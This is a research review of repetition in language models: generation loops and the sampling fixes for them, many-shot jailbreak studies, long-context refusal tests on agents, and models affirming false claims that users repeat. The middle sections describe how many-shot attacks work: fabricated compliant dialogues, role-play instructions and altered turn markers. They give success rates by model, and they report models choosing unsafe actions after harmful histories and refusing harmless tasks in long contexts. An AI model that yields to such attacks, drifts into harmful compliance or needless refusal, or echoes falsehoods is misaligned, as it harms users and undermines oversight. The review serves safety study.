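None of this explains why the first copy appears. According to Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, a model may repeat itself because it can't work out what else to do. Suppose that the reasoning texts used in training restate a known fact with probability $p$ and otherwise take the correct next step. If the model cannot tell the correct step apart from the other candidates, $n$ in all, the best it can do is to give each of them a probability of

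$$\frac{1-p}{n}$$

With $p$ = 0.3 and $n$ = 5, each candidate has a probability of 0.14, less than the 0.3 for restating the fact. Software that always picks the most likely option will restate the fact and then choose among the same options again.

Pipis and colleagues recreated this situation in a small puzzle. A model had to walk through a network with five branches, only one of which led to the goal. At each step, the training examples moved forward with probability 0.7 and went back to the start with probability 0.3. When the trained model always took its most likely move, it reached the goal 5% of the time, compared with 20% for picking a branch at random. It mostly moved back and forth between the start and the junction. Shortening the branches made the right one easier to learn, and the loops disappeared.

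They also examined a competition problem on which OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small reasoning model, got stuck in a loop. Restarted just before the loop, it looped again in all five attempts, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on, avoided the loop every time. When both models sampled at random from that point, a judge model found a useful insight in 1 of 50 continuations by the small model and 34 of 50 by the large one. This result comes from a single problem, but it fits the idea that the small model looped because it had no better way to continue.

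If this explanation is right, dull work isn't especially likely to start a loop. Labeling product reviews, for example, is easy, and the next step is always obvious. The risk would be higher in a monotonous conversation with no obvious next step, such as one where the user sends only "hi".

### Training data or the network

In *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023), Huayang Li and colleagues argue that models repeat themselves because their training text is repetitive. As Vera Zúñiga recounts, they sorted five datasets by how repetitive the text was and trained GPT-2 models on different portions. Models trained on more repetitive text repeated themselves more. They also revisited Fu and colleagues' method of merging common word pairs. Merging only the pairs that repeat in the training text worked as well as the full method, while merging the same number of random high-inflow pairs worked less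 well. The benefit therefore seems to have come from removing repetition rather than from lowering inflow itself.

The other explanation is that the cause lies in the network that training produces. In Vera Zúñiga's census, Pythia models often got stuck on one token, while GPT-Neo models trained on the same text rarely did. Among models with around 400 million parameters trained on that text, Pythia ended up repeating one token forever from 46% of starts, while RWKV and Mamba, which have different architectures, did so from 1%. But architecture doesn't fully explain the differences, because GPT-Neo has the same general design as Pythia.

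The census also compared Pythia with a version trained after its developers had removed near-duplicates from the training text. The figure barely changed, from 46% to 43%. But the cleaned text was smaller, so training went through it about one and a half times, which put some of the repetition back.

As Vera Zúñiga acknowledges, a comparison of finished models cannot refute an experiment that changed the training data. The families in the census also differ in ways other than architecture, such as how they split text into tokens and the order in which they read it. The measurement is also fragile, since four of the six models tested with 16 visible tokens instead of two never got stuck on a single token, whatever the start.

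The two explanations are compatible, since training data shapes the copying circuits. Vera Zúñiga cites a 2026 study by Aoyama and Wilcox in which the frequency of repeated word pairs determined whether induction heads formed. The puzzle built by Pipis and colleagues also shows that data affects how a fixed network behaves. When they made one training example in a thousand an endless loop, the trained model's probability of going back to the start rose toward 1 as a loop continued. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant. Bayesian updating predicts this rise for a model that has learned that a rare kind of text repeats itself.

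### Loops in reasoning models

Looping had largely disappeared from ordinary chat models but returned with reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues gave nine reasoning models problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest, and counted a response as looping if the same 30-gram (a run of 30 words or tokens) occurred at least 20 times. When the software always chose the most likely token, versions of Qwen trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of responses at 1.5 billion parameters, 49% at 7 billion and 37% at 32 billion. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of responses, compared with 4% for its teacher, QwQ-32B. A small model that had learned perfectly from its teacher would loop no more than the teacher, so the gap suggests that the small model learned imperfectly.

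Loops were also more common on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of responses to the hardest problems and 13% of those to the easiest. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning was an exception, looping more on easy problems because it often solved the problem and then kept repeating that it would now write the answer. Raising the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, removed most loops, though small models still wrote much longer answers than their teachers.

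These rates depend heavily on how a loop is defined. If ten occurrences of a 10-gram count as a loop, QwQ-32B's rate rises from 4% to 49%. Pipis and colleagues read responses that only this looser rule had flagged and found that nearly all were harmless, such as a formula used several times. A loop detector run on a monotonous conversation would presumably raise even more false alarms.

Duan and colleagues chose tasks likely to cause loops. Their 700 questions include calculating square roots to hundreds of digits, solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and analyzing logical paradoxes. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 looped on 62% of them. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, each looped on about 5% with reasoning turned on, and nearly all of those loops consisted of digits. Repeated digits are sometimes correct. For example, dividing 1 by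 7 gives 142857 over and over. The questions therefore ask for at most 500 digits, so a model that continues far past that is clearly stuck.

Duan and colleagues find no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues, but the two findings may be compatible. In Duan and colleagues' data on the Qwen3 family, loops of repeated statements fell from 10% of responses at 8 billion parameters to 4% at 32 billion, while loops of digits rose from 19% to 26%, so the total hardly changed. The larger DeepSeek-trained Qwen models also repeated statements less. Pipis and colleagues were probably counting mostly repeated statements, because contest problems seldom call for hundreds of digits.

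Loops of statements often begin before any sentence repeats word for word. The model first repeats the same ideas, with phrases like "But maybe I can try", and later repeats exact sentences. Duan and colleagues trained a detector on the models' internal states that predicted 64 to 76% of these loops, typically around 40 sentences in advance. It also raised a false alarm on 24 to 34% of normal responses, too many for it to cut off replies automatically.

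### Loops without a hard problem

In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 models short, neutral openings such as "Actually," and let them write up to 4,096 tokens. Of 256,000 texts, 6.8% became degenerate, which they define as containing a phrase of at least ten characters repeated five or more times in a row and filling at least 5% of the text. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen models. More than 96% of these loops ran until the token limit.

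Some of the looping text was polite assistant language. One of OpenAI's open-weight models alternated between thanking the user and offering further help, as if it were writing both sides of the conversation. One looping text from a Llama model also posed a privacy risk because it contained working links to someone's personal Facebook and Instagram accounts.

Kwon and Zou deliberately left out the chat formatting when they measured the 6.8%, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary chats. When they put the formatting back, the models tended to reply with a short question about what the user wanted, which leaves little room for a loop.

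Lazaridis and colleagues, by contrast, found loops in response to everyday requests. They asked Google's four Gemma 4 chat models to list all 88 constellations, the first 151 Pokémon or every episode of a television series. They distinguish tight loops, in which the model repeats a short phrase exactly until it runs out of tokens, from soft loops, in which the list continues but its entries become the same. For example, the smallest model named 47 constellations, mostly correctly, and then gave "Volans" for numbers 48 to 88. It looped in seven of eight attempts at this list. The effect of reasoning varied. When asked to list the episodes of *The Wire*, the largest model looped in five of eight attempts with reasoning on and in none with it off.

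To locate the cause, the researchers estimated how much each neuron had contributed to a loop, then edited the neurons with the highest estimates. In the smallest model, reversing the output of a single neuron removed every loop on the prompts used to find it. The final edits changed two neurons in that model, three in the next and 1,062 in the largest. In the fourth model, they disabled three larger components, called experts. On new prompts and random seeds, the number of responses with loops fell from 46 to 12 out of 384.

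That doesn't mean that a loop neuron exists. Random edits of the same size, used as a control, worked about as well as the chosen edits for one of the four models, and for the smallest model with reasoning on. The ranking of neurons also changed from one loop to the next, even for the same prompt. With more tokens available, the two larger models began to correct themselves endlessly about facts they could not recall. This fits the idea that repetition is a fallback, because removing the loop did not help the models recall the missing names.

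The soft loop is the closest of these results to a monotonous conversation, because listing 88 similar entries is a repetitive task with changing details. But the model wrote the whole list in one reply, and it failed where its knowledge apparently ran out, so the monotony may not have caused the failure.

### Sampling remedies and their costs

Top-p sampling prevents many loops from starting, but Chen and Wang show that it can make an established loop permanent. Suppose that each token of a ten-token sentence has a 95% chance of being repeated. With fully random sampling, the chance of ten more exact copies is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. With a top-p threshold of 0.9, the repeated token is the only candidate left at every step, so the loop cannot end. Depending on the model, 71% to 100% of the sentences and lines Chen and Wang tested were locked in this way by the last ten copies. Kwon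 and Zou used the same threshold, which may be why almost all of their loops ran to the limit.

The usual remedy is a penalty that lowers the score of any token that has already appeared, even when the repetition is useful. Lazaridis and colleagues found that, at a strong repetition penalty of 1.30, one Gemma model invented commands in the programming language Rust because the penalty had suppressed the real ones, and 22 of 30 programs ran to the token limit. The same setting changed "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus". A milder penalty of 1.15 did not affect the code.

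A penalty on repeated tokens could itself cause drift in a monotonous conversation. If a model labels reviews and the software subtracts 0.1 from a token's score for each earlier use, the penalty after 100 uses of "positive" is 10, which divides the odds of that label by about 22,000. A model that was 99.9% sure of "positive" would then choose it over an unused label only about 4% of the time. This requires the software to count uses across the whole conversation. Chen and Wang note that llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, counts only the last 64 tokens by default, which would avoid most of the problem.

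The DRY sampler targets sequences instead of single tokens. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, describe how it works. If the latest tokens match an earlier passage, DRY penalizes the token that would extend the match, by

$$\lambda\,\beta^{\,m-L}$$

where $m$ is the length of the match and $L$ is the length allowed before the penalty begins. With llama.cpp's defaults ($\lambda$ = 0.8, $\beta$ = 1.75, $L$ = 2), a four-token match costs 2.5 points and a ten-token match about 70. Matching restarts at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks, so that the sampler doesn't damage formatting.

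Across 16,566 texts from three models, DRY reduced the share of tokens that extended an earlier passage of four or more tokens from 12.4% to 6.5%. An ordinary repetition penalty reduced it to 8.3%. Forbidding repeated sequences outright reduced it to 4.3%, but lowered Llama 3 70B's scores on tests of knowledge and arithmetic by more than ten percentage points.

The restarts that protect formatting also limit the penalty on some loops. If a loop never has more than six tokens between the characters that trigger a restart, the match never gets longer than five tokens, and the penalty stops at 4.3 points however many times the loop repeats. In Chen and Wang's tests, 61% of such loops persisted under DRY, compared with 0.2% when the longest stretch was eight tokens. Short records, lists and lines of dialogue have stretches this short, and loops are common in them. Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of responses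 to prompts for structured text and in none of its responses to prompts for prose.

Chen and Wang add a penalty to DRY that grows with the number of times a text repeats, whatever characters it contains. This reduced loops from 167 to 34 in 1,800 structured texts, and none of the remaining loops reached the token limit.

Weidmann and colleagues, who developed the DRY repetition penalty, found that it caused no loss in arithmetic with Llama 3 70B, whereas Chen and Wang measured drops of 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points on two sets of math problems. Model size may explain the difference, since Chen and Wang used models of at most 9 billion parameters, but neither group tested this. Math solutions have to restate their own expressions, and DRY penalizes long exact repetitions.

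### Editing the attention cache

Another approach changes what the model can attend to. To avoid repeating computation, the software stores the results of processing earlier tokens in the key-value cache. When memory is short, it discards some of these results, often those for the tokens that have received the least attention. In a loop, the repeated text receives the most attention. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the software may then keep the repeated text and discard the varied text that could have led the model out of the loop.

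LoopGuard checks the end of the text for falling variety and exact repetition. When both persist, it deletes the repeated text from the cache and keeps the opening instructions, a thin sample of the older text and a little of the recent text. This lowered the share of looping runs by more than 90 percentage points. But the test prompts were designed to cause loops, and one set included instructions to draft, correct, expand and repeat. The software also always chose the most likely token, which is the setting most prone to loops.

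Xu, Wu and colleagues also argue that reusing the cache stabilizes loops. This is doubtful for a complete cache, which only stores what the model would otherwise compute again. The argument is stronger for caches that discard text when memory runs short, as it does in long conversations. In a long ledger task, however, the remedy of deleting repeated text could also delete records that the model still needs.

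### From one reply to many turns

All these loops occur within one reply. In a conversation, the next user message interrupts the model, and either the message's text or the markers of a new turn could break the loop.

But the copies remain in the context unless the software removes them. A model that has given the same reply 50 times may be more likely to give it again, through the same copying that sustains a loop. If the reply is a correct label, the repetition does no harm until the correct label changes. The loop experiments don't show how strong this effect is across turns, because they measured the probability of the next token in continuous text, not the answer to a new request. One could measure it by letting a reply loop for 20 copies, sending either the same message or an unrelated one, and comparing the answers with those from a fresh conversation.

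## Experiments that fill the context with repeated examples

In a many-shot attack, the attacker writes the repetitive text, unlike in a repetition loop, where the model writes it. The text is a fake conversation in which an assistant answers a series of harmful questions, with the real request at the end. The questions differ, but the pattern of request and willing answer repeats hundreds of times. Researchers have since replaced the harmful examples with harmless, meaningless or identical ones, which helps to separate the effects of repetition, length and content on refusals.

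### The power law

For *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues had a model without safety training write hundreds of harmful examples. They shuffled the examples and sent them as a single prompt, in most experiments to Anthropic's Claude 2.0. On requests involving violence, deception, discrimination and regulated goods, the attack failed with five examples and worked consistently with 256. The rate of harmful replies was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. About 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B give the harmful answers to questions about traits such as psychopathy.

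To find out how the effect grows, they measured the probability that the model gave to a prepared harmful answer. This can reveal a rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand, which a count of harmful replies would miss. They averaged the negative logarithm of this probability over many requests and fitted the formula

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $C$ sets the starting height, $\alpha$ sets how fast the curve falls, and $K$ is the level it approaches. If $K$ is zero, the curve is a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes, and $\alpha$ is its steepness.

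Suppose that $C$ is 8, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $K$ is zero (invented numbers). Each fourfold increase in the number of examples then halves the negative logarithm of the probability. The probability is 0.03% after one example, 1.8% after four, 14% after 16, 37% after 64 and 61% after 256. The law contains no threshold, and a model can seem immune to a handful of examples because the probability starts so low.

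Claude 2.0 followed the same kind of curve on harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions. This suggests the attack works through ordinary in-context learning, though similar curves don't prove a shared mechanism. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had steeper curves, so they needed fewer examples.

The curve can fall without harmful replies becoming more common. The formula tracks the probability of one particular answer, which for a long answer is tiny even in a model that has stopped refusing. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found that the negative logarithm of this probability fell steadily for Llama 3.1 8B as they added examples, while the attack success rate stayed close to zero over most of the range. They note that this measure tends to fall with any longer context, so they counted harmful replies instead.

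Anil and colleagues also tested whether the variety of the examples matters. When the final request involved deception, the attack failed if all the examples involved discrimination, but it worked as well as the standard attack if they came from every category except deception. Keeping to one topic therefore weakened the attack. This fits Zhang and colleagues' prediction that overlapping harmful examples add less evidence than varied ones. But the discrimination examples still differed in wording, so the test doesn't show what effect exact copies would have.

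### Training against the attack

Ordinary safety training raised $C$ but left $\alpha$ about the same. In the example above, doubling $C$ to 16 would raise the number of examples needed for a 37% chance from 64 to 256. Halving $\alpha$ instead would raise it to 4,096. Anil and colleagues then trained models on attacks of up to ten examples followed by good replies, and again only $C$ changed. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), this training "merely delayed" the harmful answers. A warning placed before and after the prompt worked better, cutting the success rate of a 205-example attack from 61% to 2%. Examples of refusals placed before the prompt cut it only to 54%.

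Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a better result from training in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 training examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and attacks that ended in a proper reply. Before this training, AI judges found 21% to 46% of the model's replies to three sets of harmful questions inappropriate when the context held 48 examples (28 in one set). In a fourth set, where the examples in the context showed an assistant insulting the user, they found 96% to 97% inappropriate. After the training, the rate was no higher than 4% in any set.

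The training also flattened the curves, contrary to what Anil and colleagues had found. For the insults, the slope changed from −0.013 to 0.001, so further examples no longer helped the attack. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference to their training data, in which half of the attacks replaced the model's usual turn markers with invented ones. The curve still fell on one set of harmful questions, and they estimated that the attack would start to work again at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They could not check this because they treated 8,192 tokens as the model's limit. Kim and colleagues, however, ran the same model at 128,000 tokens.

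Turn markers made a large difference even without the new training. When the examples used invented markers, the original model replied inappropriately to the harmful questions at most 1% of the time, though it still gave many insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that this small model couldn't parse the unfamiliar markers. In Claude 2.0, however, changing the markers seemed to make the attack more effective. Experiments that paste a history into one message may therefore give different results from a conversation with real turns.

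In a test of 200 harmless requests that look harmful, the retrained model refused fewer than the original. But in long harmless conversations, the judges preferred the original model's replies in 52% to 59% of comparisons and the retrained model's in 18% to 23%. Training the model to resist long attacks had changed how it wrote in these conversations, mainly by making it explain less and use fewer lists.

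Ackerman and Panickssery also gave both versions a long history of harmful requests that the assistant had refused, followed by another harmful request. Neither version produced a clearly inappropriate reply. However, the models refused nearly all such requests even without the history, so the test could not show whether the earlier refusals had strengthened the later ones.

### One example repeated hundreds of times

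Kim and colleagues placed up to 512 question-and-answer examples before a harmful request and varied how repetitive the examples were. Some sets contained many different examples, either all harmful or all harmless, while others repeated a single harmful or harmless example. In the sets of different examples, each example was about 250 tokens long, so 512 of them filled about 128,000 tokens. The repeated harmless examples included an equation to solve and a question about Italy's legal system. Another set used meaningless Latin-like filler in the same question-and-answer format.

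The researchers chose 50 clearly harmful test requests and used GPT-4o to judge the replies. Every test with harmless or meaningless examples also began with a role-play instruction meant to weaken refusals. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded with this instruction, first with no examples and then with 512.

| Model | No examples | Varied harmful | One harmful, repeated | Varied harmless | One harmless, repeated | Meaningless |
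|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.0 | 86.6 | 4.4 | 70.8 | 8.4 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 35.2 | 14.2 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.2 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.0 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.2 | 84.8 | 79.1 | 33.1 | 84.5 | 76.0 |

Repetition had opposite effects in the two models that changed most. Llama 3.1 70B complied 84.5% of the time after 512 copies of one harmless example and 33.1% of the time after 512 different ones. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rates were 8.4% and 70.8%. Both rates were below 5% in the other four models.

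The model families differ more clearly at shorter context lengths. With 32 harmless examples, repetition raised the success rate from 6% to 36% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 6% to 22% in Llama 3.2 3B and from 45% to 68% in Llama 3.1 70B. It lowered the rate from 42% to 16% in Qwen2.5 14B, and the other two Qwen models stayed below 7% either way.

These comparisons come close to controlling for length, but Kim and colleagues give exact token counts only for the varied sets. They ran each condition five times and list five examples of each kind for repetition, so each run probably repeated a different example. Success rates varied a lot between these runs. After a single harmful example, Llama 3.1 70B averaged 32%, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points. The runs with varied examples used the same examples in different orders, so their small spread doesn't measure how much the choice of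 examples matters. The 51-point difference in Llama 3.1 70B is probably real, but the smaller differences could depend on which example was repeated.

At full length, varied harmful examples usually had a larger effect than copies of a single one, as Zhang and colleagues would predict. Kim and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro with its safety filters off and found a success rate of 31% after 512 varied harmful examples and under 1% after 512 copies of one. But Llama 3.1 8B showed the reverse in shorter contexts, with a rate of 33% after 32 copies and zero after 32 varied examples. Meta reports that it trained Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot attacks, which may have taught the model to recognize a series of different harmful questions but not a single question repeated.

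A comparison with the version of Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training supports this explanation. In that version, harmful examples were more effective than harmless ones. Instruction training made the model more resistant to harmful examples and more vulnerable to harmless ones.

### Length against content

Kim and colleagues conclude that context length is the main cause. Their best evidence comes from filling 128,000 tokens with 128 long harmful examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. At full length, Llama 3.1 70B complied with between 80% and 88% of requests in all three cases, even though the number of examples differed sixteenfold. Qwen2.5 7B complied with between 64% and 92%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the rise was abrupt with the long and medium examples, since it complied with no more than 4% of requests at half the length.

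Content also had a large effect at a fixed length. When Kim and colleagues filled the context with continuous prose, Llama 3.1 70B complied with 95% of requests after 128,000 tokens of meaningless filler, but only 15% after the same length of essays. Qwen2.5 7B showed the opposite pattern, complying with 18% after the filler and 68% after the essays. The success rate for Llama 3.1 70B also varied with the topic of the harmful examples, from 43% for discrimination to 100% for crime, though Kim and colleagues describe the topic's influence as limited.

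In most of these results, a longer context did not make the model less safe, and in several cases it made the attack less successful. Llama 3.1 70B complied with 91% of requests after about 8,000 tokens of essays, six times its rate at full length. It complied with about 90% of requests after eight varied harmless examples, but with none after 256. At full length, four of the six models were no more likely to comply after varied examples of either kind than with no examples.

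One large change required neither a long context nor repetition. With the role-play instruction, the success rate for Llama 3.1 70B rose from 3% with no examples to 83% after one harmless example from the varied set. After a single copy of one of the examples used for repetition, it averaged 66%. The slow Bayesian shift from harmless requests cannot explain such a fast jump. An ordinary exchange after the role-play instruction may have made the instruction look less like an attack, though a single meaningless example had almost no effect.

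Harmless examples can also make a model either safer or less safe, depending on the total number of examples. Zhang and colleagues treat them as evidence against the harmful mode, so replacing harmful examples with harmless ones should make a model safer. Llama 3.1 70B fits this prediction at 512 examples, where attacks succeeded 85% of the time when all the examples were harmful, 68% when half were, and 33% when none were. With four examples, the success rate instead rose as harmless examples replaced harmful ones, from 34% to 72% to 85%.

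The role-play instruction makes these results hard to apply to ordinary chats. Kim and colleagues also tested varied harmful examples with a normal instruction to be helpful. With up to 256 examples, no model complied with more than 10% of requests. At 512, the rate was 92% for Qwen2.5 7B, 78% for Llama 3.1 70B, 22% for Qwen2.5 14B and at most about 4% for the others. The sudden failure so close to the models' maximum length suggests that they had trouble handling the length itself. The researchers did not test harmless examples with the normal instruction, so their results cannot show whether dull material alone would weaken refusals.

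### Refusals, copies and pasted histories

GPT-4o labeled each reply in these experiments as either safe or unsafe. Garbled replies and irrelevant but harmless ones would normally count as safe, so a low success rate doesn't mean that the model refused. After 512 copies of the same equation and its solution, a model might give the solution again, as the self-reinforcement effect in text loops would suggest, and this copying could explain some of the near-zero rates for repeated examples. A test of monotonous conversations should count refusals, harmful answers and degenerate text separately.

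The format may also have prevented some harmful replies. Kim and colleagues put the whole history in one block of text with plain labels for the speakers. With the normal instruction, Llama 3.1 8B complied with none of the test requests after 32 or 64 harmful examples. In Ackerman and Panickssery's tests, the same model gave inappropriate replies in 21% to 46% of cases with real turn markers, and in at most 1% with invented markers. The two groups used different requests, but the results suggest that a pasted history can have much less effect than one that looks like real turns.

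Both groups also wrote the earlier answers in advance, so neither tested a live conversation in which the model gives those answers itself. A model answering 512 harmless questions might vary its wording, correct a mistake or object to the repetition, and any of these would change the context for the final request. Kim and colleagues tested models from 2024, and later training may have changed how models handle long contexts and attacks.

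### Long harmless contexts in agents

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested how context length affects agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) by adding up to 200,000 tokens of text. It used AgentHarm, a set of harmful and harmless tasks with simulated tools, and kept only the versions with detailed instructions and a hint about which tool to use first. The added text was random tokens, fiction, articles related to the task's category, or descriptions of other tasks.

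The four models reacted differently to random tokens placed after the task:

- GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks with no added text and nearly 40% with 200,000 tokens.
- Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and refused less as the text grew. At 200,000 tokens its rate was about 10% according to the abstract, but half the starting rate according to the results section.
- DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often up to 50,000 tokens and more often near its maximum length.
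- GPT-5 refused at a consistently high rate up to 150,000 tokens, the longest context tested for it.

None of these changes resembles the sharp rise in harmful compliance that Kim and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 70B. Grok 4 Fast refused less, but its score on harmless tasks also fell to zero at 200,000 tokens. A lower refusal rate is less dangerous if the model can't complete the harmful task. But DeepSeek-V3.1 scored somewhat higher on harmful tasks up to 50,000 tokens, probably because it refused less.

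GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals aren't clearly an improvement in safety either. Its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% over the same range, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some refusals. The model may have refused because the long context confused it. In a monotonous conversation, this kind of drift could lead a model to refuse to continue harmless work. Measuring it would require harmless probe questions as well as harmful ones.

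A small share of the refusals came after the model had used at least one tool, and this share grew with longer contexts, especially in Grok 4 Fast. An agent that searches for someone's private information and then declines to publish it has already done part of the harm, but its response still counts as a refusal.

Hadeliya and colleagues put most of the added text after the task, whereas in a long conversation the old material comes before the new request. In the two models they compared, performance fell more slowly when the text came before the task. Random tokens are also almost the opposite of a repetitive conversation. The experiment shows that length can increase or decrease refusals, but not whether 200,000 tokens of nearly identical ledger entries would have the same effect.

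### Harmful histories in newer models

The content of even a very short history can change how more recent models behave. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models 100 scenarios in which an agent had already made three harmful decisions. The model then chose from two safe and two unsafe actions. With a neutral instruction, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 never chose an unsafe action. With an added instruction to stay consistent with the earlier decisions, they chose an unsafe action in 91% to 98% of scenarios.

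The same instruction had little effect after three safe decisions, and no model then chose an unsafe action in more than 8% of scenarios. Both histories contained three decisions, so the difference came from their content combined with the instruction. The number of harmful decisions also mattered. GPT-5.5 chose an unsafe action in at most 3% of scenarios after one harmful decision and in 76% after two.

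Some of the exact rates are unstable. Claude Opus 4.7 chose unsafe actions in 91% of scenarios in the main test but in about 70% when Rodríguez Salgado repeated the same condition in the test of history length. He turned off the models' reasoning where he could, so the results may not apply to models that reason before acting.

Users often ask for consistency in repetitive work, such as the same labels or format throughout. These results suggest that such a request is mostly harmless if the model's earlier responses were safe, but could lead it to repeat an earlier mistake. In a long review-labeling task, for example, a model might keep applying a discriminatory labeling rule because the user asked it not to change its approach.

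Some other work on long contexts also puts harmful material in the history. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests 15 models with contexts of up to 64,000 tokens and scatters fragments of a harmful request through the context. The model has to piece the request together before it can refuse, which is a different problem from refusing a plain request after a long harmless history.

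*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) uses a simulated user who keeps pursuing a harmful goal. All the tested models became more likely to comply as the conversation continued. For much of the conversation after turns 30 to 40, an automatic classifier still rated about half or more of the user's messages as safe, but the model's replies were safe less often, and even less often near the end. This suggests that the earlier conversation influenced the replies. However, a message that looks safe can still pursue the harmful goal indirectly, and the paper acknowledges that accumulated context may not be the only cause. A control conversation of the same length with a harmless user would show how much of the decline came from length.

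## Experiments that repeat the same message or task

In many-shot experiments, researchers write the conversation history in advance. The experiments closest to a monotonous conversation instead have the model write its own replies while the user repeats a message or keeps giving it the same kind of task. Most of these experiments measure whether the model accepts a false claim or makes mistakes, so they provide little evidence about whether it refuses harmful requests.

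### One false statement, fifty times

Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona published the most direct test in *Scientific Reports* in 2026. They wrote 100 false statements, from "Cheese is green" to "Coffee stunts your growth", and sent each one to a model 50 times in a row. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, reports that the researchers' software kept the full history, so the model's last reply followed 50 copies of the statement and 49 of its own replies. Annotators marked whether each reply affirmed or rejected the statement, without knowing which model had written it.

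GPT-3.5 affirmed 3 of the 100 statements the first time and 18 the fiftieth time. Having more chances to err can't explain the increase, because each number counts errors in a single repetition, not a running total. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Even if the 18 errors included none of the original three, a shift this lopsided would happen by chance less than 0.2% of the time.

The other models drifted much less, if at all. Out of 5,000 replies per model, GPT-3.5 affirmed the false statement in 12.3%, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 3.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 0.08% (four replies). GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-R1 were all below 1.5%. These are old models. Most date from 2024, DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, and GPT-3.5, which drifted most, is the oldest of them.

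Rodriguez and colleagues found four patterns in GPT-3.5's conversations:

- Most often, it rejected the statement every time.
- Sometimes it rejected the statement at first, later began to agree, and then went back and forth.
- Sometimes it switched rapidly between agreeing and disagreeing from early on.
- Sometimes it agreed throughout.

The two patterns with switching are hard to explain as the model copying its earlier replies. After 20 rejections in a row, the self-reinforcement seen in text loops should make another rejection more likely. GPT-3.5 sometimes agreed anyway, so something must have outweighed the influence of those replies. After agreeing, it often switched back, which also seems inconsistent with copying.

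Obscure statements were somewhat more likely to be affirmed. Rodriguez and colleagues measured obscurity by the number of Google results for a statement, and the obscure ones made up 18% of the prompts but 23.4% of the affirmations.

### What could have changed the answers

Neither Hedrih's account nor ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026) describes a length-matched control. Without one, the rise from 3 to 18 could come from the longer context, the repeated text, or the meaning of the repetition. A user who sends "Cheese is green" 50 times despite being corrected is in effect stubbornly disagreeing, so the experiment combines monotony with social pressure.

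Simple controls could separate these causes. Researchers could send 49 unrelated questions and then the false statement, to measure the effect of length. They could also repeat a harmless question 49 times before the false statement, which would keep the monotony but remove the disagreement. Finally, they could repeat true statements. If GPT-3.5 began to reject those, its answers would be getting noisier rather than more agreeable. Rodriguez and colleagues also ran GPT-3.5 with 10 and 25 repetitions, but those conversations repeated the false statement too, so they can't serve as controls.

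The scoring also counted a reply as an affirmation if it rejected the statement but contained some other significant falsehood. Some affirmations may therefore be errors in an explanation rather than agreement with the user. This matters most for models with very few affirmations, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers took replies that had affirmed a false statement and submitted them to the same model in a new conversation. *Study*, a University of Arizona news article by Kelley, reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected every error. This suggests that these models had the right information and that the original conversation had kept them from using it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none of its four errors, which may mean that it was simply wrong about those facts. The comparison isn't exact, because the model was checking a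 full reply in the new conversation instead of the user's short statement.

### Repetition and persuasion

Rodriguez and colleagues also sent a sequence of 33 prompts that escalated from mild disagreement to insults and occasionally repeated the false statement. DeepSeek-R1 affirmed falsehoods in 22.2% of these replies, compared with under 1.5% when the user only repeated the statement. These conversations were shorter, so length can't explain the increase. But the true rate could be much lower, because many of DeepSeek-R1's replies were sarcastic and, according to ScholarPeer, annotators agreed least often about this model.

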